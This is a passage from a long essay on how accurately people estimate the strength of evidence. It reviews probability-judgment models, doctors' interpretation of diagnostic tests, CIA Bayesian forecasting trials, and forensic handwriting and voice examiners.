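| Bayesian sampler | 14% | 74% | 26% | 2.8 | 23.9% | 1.9 |

The noise model's answers agree perfectly with one another, but they imply that the evidence is much weaker than it is. The Bayesian sampler's answers are inconsistent, although both of the likelihood ratios they imply are closer to the true value. Both models are about probabilities, so neither predicts what people would say if asked directly for a likelihood ratio.

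To tell the noise model from the Bayesian sampler, Zhu and colleagues needed events that usually occur together. They asked 59 students about "icy" and "frosty" weather, which is rare in England, and "normal" and "typical" weather, which is common. In one test, they took each student's estimates of the chance of ice on frosty days and on other days, weighted each by how common the student thought such days were, and added the results. The total should equal the student's estimate of the overall chance of ice. The noise model predicts that the two will match on average, while the Bayesian sampler predicts totals that are too high for rare events and too low for common ones.

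Each pair of words had four such tests. All four totals were too high for icy and frosty weather, and three of the four were reliably too low for normal and typical weather. If the Bayesian sampler is correct, these violations are small, because its formula limits the average gap to 12.5 percentage points. In an experiment with 84 other students and more loosely related events, such as cold and rain, the totals were mostly indistinguishable from the correct ones.

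The Bayesian sampler best explained the average answers of 40 of the 59 students, and of 52 of the 84. But the noise model explained the spread of individual answers as well or better if people could draw on many remembered cases. *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments* (Powell, 2023) also notes that the models differ on this spread. With eight recalled cases and one imaginary case of each kind, for example, the Bayesian sampler's answers always fall between 10% and 90%, so the ratio of the two likelihoods cannot exceed 9:1.

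### Before and after the evidence

The weather questions were hypothetical. People estimated the chance of frost on an icy day, but they did not then learn that the day was icy. Bayesian theory also covers what people should believe once they learn something. According to Howson in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, a person's probability for A after learning B should equal their earlier probability for A given B.

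To test this, a researcher has to ask the same person twice. Suppose someone puts the probability of an invasion at 10% and says they would raise it to 30% if troops massed on the border. When troops do mass there, the person raises it to 55%. The predicted update implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.9:1, and the actual update implies 11:1. The person may have overreacted, or the troops may have arrived with field hospitals, which the question didn't mention. Howson's rule applies only if the person learns exactly what the question described.

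An experiment with coloured balls would remove that excuse, but experiments on updating, like Gonzalez-Fernandez's, usually ask for people's beliefs only after they have seen the evidence. Political experts have made commitments in advance, but about real events, where memory and excuses complicate the comparison.

When people say in advance how they would update, their answers can reveal incoherence even if nobody asks them again later. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance now can't coherently expect to give it 30% if troops appear and 12% if they don't, because the current figure has to lie between the other two. If the answers are 30% and 8%, coherence requires the person to think troops have about a 9% chance of appearing, which a researcher can check by asking.

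### Giving coherent people more weight

If coherent people tend to be more accurate, someone combining forecasts could give their answers more weight before the outcomes are known. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski and colleagues, 2013) tested this with data from two studies. In one set of experiments, 58 students judged related statements on 60 topics, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was.

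Suppose a student gives these three statements probabilities of 70%, 20% and 60%. The first two should add up to the last, and the closest figures that do are 60%, 10% and 70%. The size of the correction measures how incoherent the student was. Karvetski and colleagues averaged the corrected answers, giving more weight to people whose answers needed less correction. This improved on a simple average of the original answers by up to 30%.

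Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed these answers with a different measure of error and compared only averages of corrected answers. Weighting students by their coherence reduced the error by up to 21.4%. This worked best when students judged one statement from every topic before the next statement about the moon. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will be coherent without trying, but one who guessed will probably have forgotten the guess by then. Weighting students by their coherence on other topics helped much less, so coherence seems to have been a sign of knowing the answer rather than of being a good judge in general.

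Collins and colleagues found a larger gain, up to 38.0%, in experiments where 2,858 people reasoned about the genes of two imaginary species of turtle. Half received priors and likelihoods and worked out the remaining probabilities, and the others worked backwards to the priors and likelihoods. The right answers followed from the figures people received, so anyone who combined those figures coherently was also accurate. We can therefore infer little from this gain about evidence whose strength people have to judge for themselves.

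Four people in the turtle experiments answered 50% to every question. Their answers were coherent but off by about 25 percentage points. When the coherence weighting was very strong, adding people to the group could make the average worse, because the group was then more likely to include one of these four. The three-question test has the same weakness, because someone who doesn't know may answer 50% for the prior, both likelihoods and the posterior, and these answers agree with one another whatever the evidence is.

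### What rounding does to small probabilities

The test becomes unreliable when a hypothesis is improbable, because changing a small prior by one percentage point has a large effect on the odds. The table shows the implied ratio for someone whose posterior is 5%, and the range it could fall in if the person rounded both probabilities to the nearest whole percent.

| Stated prior | Implied ratio | Range allowed by rounding |
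|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 3.1 to 11.6 |
| 2% | 2.6 | 1.8 to 3.8 |
| 3% | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.3 |

Rounding can make coherent answers look incoherent. Suppose a person states a prior of 1%, a likelihood ratio of 10 and a posterior of 5%. A prior of 0.5% and a ratio of 10 give a posterior of 4.8%, so the person may have rounded both probabilities up.

Zhu and colleagues note that people often round to the nearest 5 or 10 points, which makes the implied ratio much less certain. If someone rounds to the nearest 5 points and says 5% both before and after the evidence, the implied ratio could be anything from 3.2:1 in favour of the hypothesis to 3.2:1 against it. The same rounding matters less near the middle of the scale. A move from 50% to 60% implies a ratio of 1.5:1, and rounding means it could be anything from 1.2:1 to 1.8:1.

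If people cautiously pulled their answers towards 50%, as in the Bayesian sampler, small probabilities would be distorted further. With d at 0.1, the average answers for 1% and 5% are 10.8% and 14%, so the implied ratio falls from 5.2 to 1.3. Checks designed for probabilities can also miss large differences in odds. In the turtle experiments, Collins and colleagues sensibly ignored discrepancies of up to 0.01 to allow for rounding, but moving from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds.

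A directly stated ratio avoids this problem, because nobody has to calculate it from two small numbers. People round ratios too, but with less effect. Someone who thinks the evidence is worth 2.6:1 and says "three" would turn a prior of 2% into 5.8% instead of 5.0%. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* cites research that found an advantage in deriving probabilities from relative judgments. This gives some support to asking people to compare, though the research wasn't about likelihood ratios. A stated ratio still contains any mistake the person made about the evidence, such as forgetting the alternative hypothesis, and those mistakes can be much larger than the difference between 2.6 and 3.

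## How accurate are doctors' judgments of diagnostic evidence?

A person's probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be wrong, so testing their accuracy requires evidence whose strength researchers have measured. Medicine has more of this evidence than most fields. Researchers can follow patients until they know who had a disease, then count how often a symptom or test result occurred in patients with and without the disease. Schneider's study of nurses had no such counts, but other researchers have compared doctors' judgments with the measured figures.

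### From test accuracy to a likelihood ratio

Doctors usually describe a test by two percentages. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. If a test is positive for 90 of 100 people who have a disease and for 20 of 100 who don't, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 80%.

ratio for a positive result = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5

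ratio for a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity = 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125

The negative result favours "no disease" by 8:1, so it is stronger evidence than the positive one. If 10% of similar patients have the disease, a positive result raises the probability to 33% and a negative result lowers it to 1.4%.

Doctors are much more familiar with sensitivity and specificity than with likelihood ratios. Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015) reviewed 24 studies in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* In one study, 76% of participants could define sensitivity and 80% could define specificity, but only 17% could define the likelihood ratio for a positive result. In another, fewer than 1% of doctors said they knew and used likelihood ratios. A doctor might still have a good sense of how strong a test result is without knowing the term.

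### One program, two sets of numbers

In the early 1970s, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds tested doctors' diagnoses of sudden abdominal pain against those of a computer program. The program used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probabilities of seven diagnoses from the patient's history and examination findings. Surgery usually revealed the correct diagnosis. *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) compared the program with the hospital's doctors on 304 patients. According to Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the program did better than even the most senior doctors.

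The program used figures for how often each symptom occurs with each disease, which the team had obtained by surveying real patients. Several researchers at the time wanted to replace such surveys with doctors' estimates. In another 1972 paper, Leaper, de Dombal and colleagues tried this by giving the program clinicians' estimates. Its performance fell significantly, and they concluded that large surveys were still necessary.

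The program combined the evidence both times, so the drop came from the clinicians' estimates being worse than the counts, not from misaggregation. Misperception seemed to play little part in the poker-chip experiments, but there the experimenter told people the chances, whereas the clinicians had to estimate them from experience. The clinicians gave likelihoods rather than ratios, so the result is stronger evidence against asking doctors for likelihoods than against asking them for ratios, in which some of the errors might cancel.

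Counts from one hospital can also be misleading in another. Hasman writes that doctors in different places understood the same terms differently, which changes how often a "symptom" occurs with each disease. *How accurate is computer-aided diagnosis?* (1989) reports that a program for acute abdominal pain was right in only 48 to 59% of cases at three Scottish hospitals.

Adams, Chan and colleagues had more success with the Leeds system (*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, 1986). They installed it in eight centres and studied 16,737 patients, and doctors' diagnostic accuracy rose from about 45% to 65%. But the doctors also filled in a structured form for each patient, and Hasman thinks the form alone improved their diagnoses because they recorded more of the relevant facts. The improvement is therefore a poor measure of how much the counted frequencies helped.

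### The 95% answer

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard what has become the best-known question about doctors and evidence. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? If the test catches every case, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:50, a probability of about 2%. According to a blog of the medical journal NEJM, only 11 of the 60 answered correctly, and 27 said 95%. When other Harvard researchers repeated the question in 2014, 2 of 10 students and 6 of 25 senior doctors answered correctly. The most common answer was again 95%, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*.

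An answer of 95% implies a likelihood ratio of about 19,000, which nobody can have believed. As in the taxicab problem, people could reach this answer by ignoring the prior or by committing the inverse fallacy.

Asking about a negative result as well as a positive one helps to separate these explanations. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, did this with 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care, using a version of the problem that stated the sensitivity was 100%. Such a test gives no false negatives, so the right answer after a negative result is 0% whatever the prior, and someone whose only mistake was to ignore the prior would still give it. The median answer was 5%. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities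 regardless of the test results*, found the same medians among 414 family doctors in Istanbul, 95% after a positive result and 5% after a negative one. Many of these doctors seem to have read "95%" as the chance that any result is right.

Whiting and colleagues found similar errors throughout their review. In the 13 studies that counted correct answers to problems like this, the share of participants who answered correctly ranged from 0% to 61%. In one study, 56% of participants gave a higher probability of disease after a negative test result than before it.

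### Wrong priors and wrong ratios

Morgan and colleagues' main questions were closer to ordinary practice. They described four patients without giving statistics and asked for the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. They then calculated the likelihood ratios implied by each person's answers and compared them with the published evidence. The table shows the medians for a positive result.

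| Disease and test | Prior, practitioners | Prior, evidence | Implied ratio, practitioners | Ratio, evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% | 25–42% | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 44 | 13–33 |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise stress test | 10% | 1–4.4% | 21 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% | 0–1% | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Practitioners' priors were too high in all four cases. Their median estimate of the probability of cancer after a positive mammogram was 50%, when it should have been 3 to 9%. The high prior is enough to explain this error, because someone who started from 5% and used the correct likelihood ratio would have said 41 to 63%. With the correct prior, the practitioners' ratio of 44 would have given 8 to 12%, close to the correct range.

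With the stress test, misjudging the likelihood ratio caused more of the error. The median estimate of the chance of disease after a positive result was 70%, but the true figure was 2 to 11%. A prior of 10% with the correct ratio would have given only 18 to 23%. A positive stress test should only slightly more than double the odds of disease, but the practitioners treated it as about as strong as a positive mammogram actually is. That error is far larger than the one people made with playing cards that gave similarly strong evidence.

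For negative results, the median implied likelihood ratio was close to the ratio supported by the evidence on three of the tests. For mammograms it was 1.0, when it should have been between 0.05 and 0.24. A negative mammogram should have lowered a probability of 5% to about 1% or less, but the typical practitioner left it at 5%.

These medians make individual doctors look more accurate than they were. The practitioners' median ratio for a urine culture was 9.0, which matched the evidence exactly, but the middle half of the doctors in training ranged from 1.9 to 44. Some of the highest ratios result from how they were calculated. A probability of 100% has no finite odds, so Morgan and colleagues counted it as 99.9%. A doctor who goes from 95% to "100%" therefore has an implied ratio of 53, but may have meant only "almost certain". In the pneumonia case, a quarter of the fully trained doctors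 had a ratio at least that high.

Some of the apparent errors in the priors may also be different readings of the question. Many of the practitioners worked in teaching hospitals, where patients are more likely to have the disease than the general population. The man with the supposed urinary infection had foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. Doctors now classify bacteria in the urine without symptoms as a separate condition, so a practitioner who used the older definition would have given a higher prior. Doctors also have reason to worry more about missing a disease than about a false alarm. *Estimating disease likelihood*, an editorial in an Australian medical journal, suggests that they act even on risks they consider low because they want to avoid later regret. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, 73% of respondents would have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia even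 after a clear X-ray.

Ataç and colleagues adapted these cases for Istanbul and added others. They didn't calculate likelihood ratios, but the doctors' median estimates allow a rough comparison. For bowel cancer, the median prior was 5%, about 80 times too high. A positive stool test raised it to 40%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 13, close to the ratio of about 12 implied by published figures. For cervical cancer, the doctors' estimates imply a ratio of 19, and the published figures imply 14. The doctors were far off on how common the cancers are, but roughly right about how much a positive screening test should change the odds.

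Doctors made the opposite mistake with pneumonia. A positive X-ray raised their estimate of its probability from 20% to 85%, a likelihood ratio of 23, while the evidence supported a rise from 5% to 6.2%, a ratio of only 1.3. Morgan and colleagues' experts had put the ratio for a chest X-ray at 2.6, so even in medicine the "true" ratio depends on which studies one counts.

### Giving doctors the ratio

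Researchers have tried several ways of telling doctors how strong a test is. Whiting and colleagues found six studies that used likelihood ratios, with mixed results. Steurer and colleagues got more accurate answers from general practitioners with ratios than with sensitivity and specificity. So did Moreira and colleagues, who replaced the number with labels from "quite useless" to "very strong". Two other teams found that ratios made answers worse. In a randomised trial by Puhan and colleagues, doctors did about equally badly with percentages and with ratios described in words.

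Pictures look more promising. Puhan and colleagues also showed the strength of a result as a row of five circles, with more filled in for stronger evidence, and Whiting and colleagues report that this improved the estimates. Ataç and colleagues cite a study in which 8% of answers were right when people were given sensitivity and specificity, 34% when given a likelihood ratio and 73% when given a graph. Natural frequencies also led to more accurate answers than percentages in all five studies that compared them.

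The likelihood ratio has an advantage when there is more than one test, because a person can multiply the odds again for each new result. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, tested this with 329 students of medicine and psychology. If a virus infects 10 people in 1,000 and a positive test has a likelihood ratio of 8, the odds of infection are 80:990 after one positive test and 640:990 after a second, independent one.

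| Correct answers | Natural frequencies | Odds and ratios |
|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 36% | 22% |
| Two positive tests | 5% | 11% |

Ratios led to better results with two tests, but nearly nine in ten students still failed. The wording may partly explain this. Schulz and colleagues told students that a positive test makes the "chance" of infection eight times as high, which is true of the odds but not of the probability. An eightfold increase in a probability of 1% gives 8%, or odds of 80:920. Answers of this kind, with the first number right and the second wrong, were the most common mistake in the single-test problem. With a prior of 20%, the same reading would give an impossible probability of 160%.

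The students in Schulz and colleagues' trial only had to apply a ratio they were given. Perneger and Courvoisier (2010), in *Interpretation of evidence in data by untrained medical students*, came closer to testing judgment. They showed 842 students how scores on an imaginary test were distributed among healthy and sick people, then asked what a particular score meant. In one version, the score was unusual for a healthy person but even more unusual for a sick one, so it was evidence against the disease. Only 7.5% of the students took it as evidence for the disease. People often forget the alternative hypothesis, but few of these students seem to have done so when they could see both distributions.

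### What experience teaches

Doctors can fairly reply that surveys like these are artificial. Most diagnosis consists of recognising patterns, and one participant told Morgan and colleagues that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". Data on 6,387 patients with abdominal pain give this view some support. CLRC, a machine-learning centre at Royal Holloway, University of London, analysed the data with an Edinburgh hospital. Consultants diagnosed 76% of cases correctly, registrars 65% and junior doctors 61%. A simple Bayesian program that had learned from thousands of cases diagnosed 74% correctly, so the consultants did as well as the program.

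But a doctor can name the right disease just by seeing which one fits best, even if every likelihood ratio the doctor has in mind is too large. Similarly, people judging painted sticks were much better at ranking the evidence than at putting numbers on it.

When doctors give numbers, experience seems to improve their priors more than their likelihood ratios. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, fully trained doctors put the chance of breast cancer before testing at 2%, while doctors in training put it at 5%. For heart disease, the figures were 5% and 10%. But the fully trained doctors' implied ratio for a positive mammogram was 55, further from the truth than the trainees' 36. For a positive stress test, the two groups were almost equally wrong, with implied ratios of 19 and 23. Whiting and colleagues cite two studies in which qualified doctors did no better than students at working out probabilities,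 and one in which newly qualified doctors did better than experienced ones.

Specialists make similar errors. *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan for the diagnosis of Pneumocystis* describes interviews with 25 doctors about a rare pneumonia in intensive-care patients with weakened immune systems. The doctors overestimated how common it was by 16 percentage points and its probability after testing by 22 to 27 points, depending on the test. The five experts among them also overestimated. After the doctors saw the real figures, their errors shrank to about three points.

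Everyday practice rarely provides figures like that. To learn how strongly a clear mammogram counts against cancer, a doctor would have to find out which of the women with clear mammograms had cancer, and most of these women go home. Doctors may also not notice that they lack this information. Hasman describes a study of an emergency department in which doctors in training were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of those diagnoses were correct.

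## How accurate are intelligence analysts and forensic examiners?

An intelligence agency rarely has past cases to count because each crisis happens only once, whereas a hospital can count how often a symptom occurs with a disease. From 1967 the CIA nevertheless tried the method Edwards had developed in the laboratory, and its staff described the trials in the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*.

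### A replay of the Cuban missile crisis

*A Theorem for Prediction*, by the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, describes a 1967 trial in which the agency reviewed the evidence it had in 1962, before photographs showed Soviet missiles in Cuba. The trial compared the hypothesis that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to the island with the hypothesis that it would stop short of that. The starting odds, for January 1962, were 10:1 against missiles.

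Most of the ratios were probably modest. Signs of friction between Cuba and the Soviet Union had a ratio of 1.2:1 against missiles, and reports of Cubans hinting that their country would be much stronger by September had a ratio of 1.5:1 in favour. The odds against missiles fell to 3:1 by mid-September and to even by the end of the first week of October, about a week before the photographs.

The September figure agreed with the official estimate of the time, which was wrong. Zlotnick thought it might be best to report only how far the evidence had moved the odds, because with few separate pieces of evidence, the starting odds had a large influence on the result. All the evidence up to October favoured missiles by 10:1, so a trial that started at 100:1 against missiles would have ended at 10:1 against. The people who chose the ratios in 1967 also knew how the crisis had ended.

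Some reports might have been inventions, so the agency rated the reliability of each source and used the rating as an exponent:

adjusted ratio = (stated ratio)^reliability

The Cuban hints had a reliability of 0.5, which reduced their ratio from 1.5 to 1.22. The formula works for weak evidence but gives too high a ratio for strong evidence. Suppose the prior odds are even, half of all such reports are inventions, and inventions are equally common under both hypotheses. If the reported evidence has a ratio of 1.5:1, the report has a ratio of 1.22:1, which matches the formula. If the evidence has a ratio of 100:1, the report has a ratio of only 2.9:1, but the formula gives 10:1.

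An analyst's prior can also influence the likelihood ratio through reliability ratings. Before 1962, more than 200 reports from agents and refugees had alleged that there were missiles in Cuba, and aerial photographs had confirmed none of them. An analyst who thinks the Soviet Union would never send missiles will rate a new report as unreliable for that reason. Zlotnick's solution was to ignore whether the report was true and ask how much more likely such unconfirmed reports would be if missiles were coming than if they were not.

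### Judging only the ratio

*Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a 1970 conference paper by Zlotnick, describes how analysts worked in the agency's tests. As in Edwards's PIP, once the analysts had starting odds, they gave only a likelihood ratio for each new item, and a machine updated the odds. Zlotnick hoped this would make it easier for analysts to change their views, since they no longer had to defend opinions already on record. Neither of his articles states how many analysts took part, and the second says only that the results were interesting enough to justify more tests.

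One difficulty he describes is that evidence about a government's policy goes out of date, because governments change their minds. In the summer of 1962 Soviet leaders said that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, but that assurance was weaker evidence in September than in July. Analysts therefore had to keep going back to old items, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

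Other evidence affects the predicted event instead of reflecting it. President Kennedy warned publicly against putting missiles in Cuba. He was more likely to say this if missiles were coming, so an analyst applying the rule mechanically would raise the odds on missiles, although Kennedy hoped his warning would prevent them. For such cases Zlotnick suggested asking what the odds would be now if they had been 1 to 1 before the warning. The answer equals the likelihood ratio, but the analyst must again judge the probability of the hypothesis directly.

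Evidence can also lose its value as a crisis develops. Suppose a large country is 90% likely to move troops to a small neighbour's border if it plans to invade, 85% likely if it only wants to frighten its neighbour, and 5% likely if it intends neither. Early on, if it isn't planning to invade, there is a 20% chance that it wants to frighten its neighbour, so the troop movement favours invasion by 4.3:1. After weeks of threats, that chance has risen to 95%, and the same movement favours invasion by only 1.1:1. Zlotnick thought experienced analysts would recognise this because they had seen ambiguous evidence look obvious in hindsight.

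### Six analysts and a war that did not happen

In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* reports a trial with six senior analysts from six CIA offices. At the end of August the analysts put the chance of an attack in September at 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%.

Each week, the analysts gave a new probability of war by intuition. They also listed the events that had influenced them, and the organisers merged the lists. For every event on the merged list, each analyst estimated the probability that it had happened, its probability if an attack was coming, and its probability if not. A version of Bayes' theorem turned these answers into a second probability of war. Unlike Zlotnick's analysts, these six gave pairs of likelihoods, which Edwards's team had found hard to judge.

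The computed probability was always lower than the intuitive one for five of the six analysts and always higher for Analyst B, who had started at 85%. There was no attack, so Fisk counted the method as better for those five.

The analysts disagreed sharply about single items. Analyst E treated Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's visit to Peking that September as a very strong sign that there would be no war, while Analyst B thought it irrelevant. Some analysts also denied that events on the list had happened at all. Before the trial, such disagreements had been hard to identify because analysts simply accused one another of overlooking facts. Fisk thought the written record might be the method's main benefit, and did not claim that the method improved forecasts.

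The trial could not have shown much about forecasting. Suppose one method gives war a 10% chance and another gives it 5%. A month of peace, which the methods rate 90% and 95% likely, favours the second by only 1.06:1, while a war would have favoured the first by 2:1. It would take 56 peaceful months in a row to favour the second by 20:1. A rule that halved every intuitive probability would also have beaten all six analysts. The five successes are not independent, because all six analysts were judging the same September.

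Trials like this can expose false alarms, because a month without war counts against someone who was nearly sure of it. They cannot show whether a method would warn of a real attack. Zlotnick recognized that the agency would need many tests to catch a few surprises, and that it could not choose the surprising cases in advance.

### Regular reports on the Middle East

In the mid-1970s the CIA's Office of Political Research used the method in three series of reports. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, lists their topics as a North Vietnamese offensive in 1974, war between the Soviet Union and China, and war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. He does not say how many analysts took part.

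The analysts first submitted any items they thought relevant, and their choices overlapped surprisingly little. A coordinator sent everyone the combined list without names, and each analyst rated the items alone. In Schweitzer's example, an analyst gives a 10% chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria. Israel's finance minister then says the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst puts the chance of this statement at 99% if an attack is planned and 80% if not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.24, which raises the probability of a planned attack to 12%.

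No particular sentence has a 99% chance of being spoken, so such figures presumably measure how well the statement fits each hypothesis. Scoring fit this way limits the ratio, because neither figure can exceed 100%. If an analyst has already given 80% to "no attack", the ratio in favour of an attack can be at most 1.25:1.

None of the hostilities considered in the reports occurred during the periods studied. Schweitzer found that the computed probabilities moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' intuitive estimates did, which is weak evidence of the same kind as Fisk's. He says analysts often disagreed about items, but gives no figures for any single item.

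The practical problems were considerable. The reports were at least three days old when they reached readers, too late to be useful in a crisis. The question always concerned the next 30 days, so the coordinators had to discard old evidence and recalculate. A few analysts needed constant retraining in using probabilities. Some analysts occasionally slanted their ratings to get the result they wanted, until the office took their names off the computed charts and gave them a separate chart for their hunches.

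### Later experiments with analysts

Psychologists have since tested analysts on invented problems with a correct answer. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, 2018) gave 50 British analysts a problem about a detained man who belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 features were in each tribe. Assuming the features were independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities that he belonged to each one, given his features, were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

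Half the analysts had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that the American and British governments recommend. Its users rate how consistent each item of evidence is with each hypothesis, then add up only the inconsistencies. They therefore ignore how strongly an item supports a hypothesis, which is half of what a likelihood ratio compares.

The trained analysts were much better at rating which features were useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a measure of the features' true value, compared with 0.17 for the untrained analysts. But their probabilities were no more accurate. They were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the untrained analysts, a difference that could be due to chance. The probabilities for the four tribes should add up to 100%, but the trained analysts' added up to 177% and the untrained analysts'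 to 154%.

Mandel and colleagues reduced the average error from 23 points to 15 by adjusting each person's answers to add up to 100%, and to 9 by also averaging all 50 people. That final error was only about one point lower than if someone had ignored all 12 features and repeated the tribes' shares of the population.

In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) had better results with a short lesson on drawing trees of natural frequencies. The probabilities that 43 Canadian trainees gave for two exclusive possibilities added up to 91% on average before the lesson and 99% after it. Excluding three trainees who had mostly answered 50%, the share whose answers always added up to 100% rose from 54% to 83%. However, the second test came straight after the lesson, and there was no untrained group for comparison. The trainees also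 received all the likelihoods, so they learned to combine evidence without having to judge its strength.

### Handwriting and the missing frequencies

Many forensic scientists now want examiners to report likelihood ratios instead of declaring a match. For handwriting, this requires knowing how common a feature is. The Psychonomic Society's *Who kidnapped Charles Lindbergh, Jr?* mentions that 2.1% of writers in an American database print a lower-case z in two strokes. Suppose a threatening letter has this feature, and the suspect always writes that way. The match is certain if the suspect wrote the letter and has a 2.1% probability if a random person did, so the likelihood ratio is about 48. An examiner who believes 20% of people write this way would report a ratio of 5.

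In *What do the experts know?*, Martire, Growns and Navarro (2018) tested such beliefs just before the database became public. They asked 18 handwriting experts and 77 untrained people how common 60 features were in the handwriting of American adults. The experts were off by 21 percentage points on average and the untrained people by 26. Someone who answered 50% every time would have been off by 25.

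American experts made slightly smaller errors than foreign experts (20 points against 22), but untrained Americans made larger errors than untrained foreigners (28 against 24), so everyday exposure to American handwriting doesn't seem to help by itself. A statistical model that pooled everyone's answers, giving more weight to the more consistent people, reduced the error to 14.7 points.

Measuring errors in percentage points also hides how much they distort the likelihood ratio, especially for rare features, which matter most in court. If an examiner's estimate is 20 points too high for a feature that half of writers share, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.4. For a feature that 2% share, the same error reduces the ratio from 50 to 4.5.

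Like the hospital consultants, examiners seem to be better at making decisions, such as whether two samples match, than at estimating numbers. Martire and colleagues cite earlier research in which handwriting examiners judged matches very accurately. *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis* (Tangen, Kent and Searston, 2020) found that fingerprint experts greatly outperformed novices, especially in avoiding false matches, though they still made mistakes.

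### People against voice software

In *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022) asked listeners directly for likelihood ratios. Listeners heard 61 pairs of recordings, made to resemble a noisy telephone call and a police interview. For each pair, they stated how many times more likely the properties of the voices were if one man was speaking than if two were, or the reverse. The researchers knew whether each pair came from one man or two, so they could score the ratios without knowing the correct ratio for any pair.

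Their score penalises a ratio more the further it favours the wrong answer. The penalty for a ratio R is log₂(1 + 1/R) when the speakers are the same and log₂(1 + R) when they differ. The score averages the mean penalties for the two kinds of pair. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 1:1 scores 1.

Suppose a listener favors the correct answer 90% of the time for both kinds of pair. The score is 0.47 if the listener always states 9:1, 0.68 if they always state 100:1, and almost exactly 1 if they always state 1,000:1, which is no better than having no evidence.

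The software scored 0.42 on these short recordings and had scored 0.21 on longer ones. It outperformed all 226 listeners, according to Biometric Update's *Voice biometrics software outperforms humans in courtroom setting*. But the listeners were members of the public, and some may have stated how certain they felt instead of a ratio. Basu and colleagues cite two older studies in which trained practitioners did as well as software or better, although software has improved a lot since.

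### Calibrating a set of ratios

Once there are enough known cases, someone can correct a person's ratios by treating each statement as evidence in its own right. Suppose an examiner judges 200 pairs of samples from the same writer and 200 from different writers. The examiner says "100:1 for the same writer" about 60 of the first group and 6 of the second:

calibrated ratio = 60/200 ÷ 6/200 = 10

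When this examiner says 100:1, the court should therefore hear 10:1. With few cases for each answer, it is better to fit a line through all of them:

log calibrated ratio = a + b × log stated ratio

Here a corrects a bias towards one hypothesis, and b corrects ratios that are too extreme or too close to 1. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a ratio of 100:1 becomes 10:1, and 10:1 becomes about 3:1. This method requires only knowing who wrote each sample, whereas Phillips needed the true ratio for every pair of letters to correct the newspaper editors' bias.

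The known cases have to resemble the new one, as the software's lower accuracy on short recordings shows. They also have to come from the same examiner. In one study that Basu and colleagues review, some listeners judged 10% of different-speaker pairs to be the same speaker and others judged 97% to be, so one correction could not suit them all. Calibration also cannot supply information that a person lacks. In another study, pooled listeners scored 1 on difficult recordings even after calibration.

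### Feedback, counts and narrow hypotheses

Schweitzer describes a more promising use of Bayes' theorem at the CIA, to identify military units in photographs. A group of ten tanks might have a 90% chance of appearing in a motorised rifle battalion and a 10% chance in an infantry unit, a likelihood ratio of 9:1. The analysts began by guessing these percentages and later added figures from a study of known units. Schweitzer gives no accuracy figures, but unlike the forecasts of war, this task had features to count, a short list of specific hypotheses, and cases in which the analysts could learn the right answer.

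Having only some of these advantages is not enough. Handwriting examiners look at countable features, but until the database appeared they could not check their sense of how common a feature was. The analysts with the four tribes had exact percentages and narrow hypotheses, but they had to combine 12 features themselves and received no feedback. The voice software was trained on known pairs, compared only two hypotheses, and combined the evidence by computer.

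Analysts B and E had no such help in judging Kosygin's visit. Nobody had a record of how often premiers visit countries they are about to attack, and nobody could tell from the peace that followed which analyst had judged the visit correctly.

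## Do people remember what they believed, and keep to the updates they promised?

The CIA analysts who followed the Sino-Soviet dispute wrote down a new probability every week. Most people who say that news changed their mind have no such record, so they report their prior from memory, and any error in it affects the likelihood ratio implied by their update.

Suppose someone put the chance of a war at 10% and, after a month of bad news, puts it at 40%. The odds have gone from 1:9 to 2:3, which implies a likelihood ratio of 6. The table shows how the implied ratio changes if the person remembers a different starting point.

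| Remembered prior | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12.7 |
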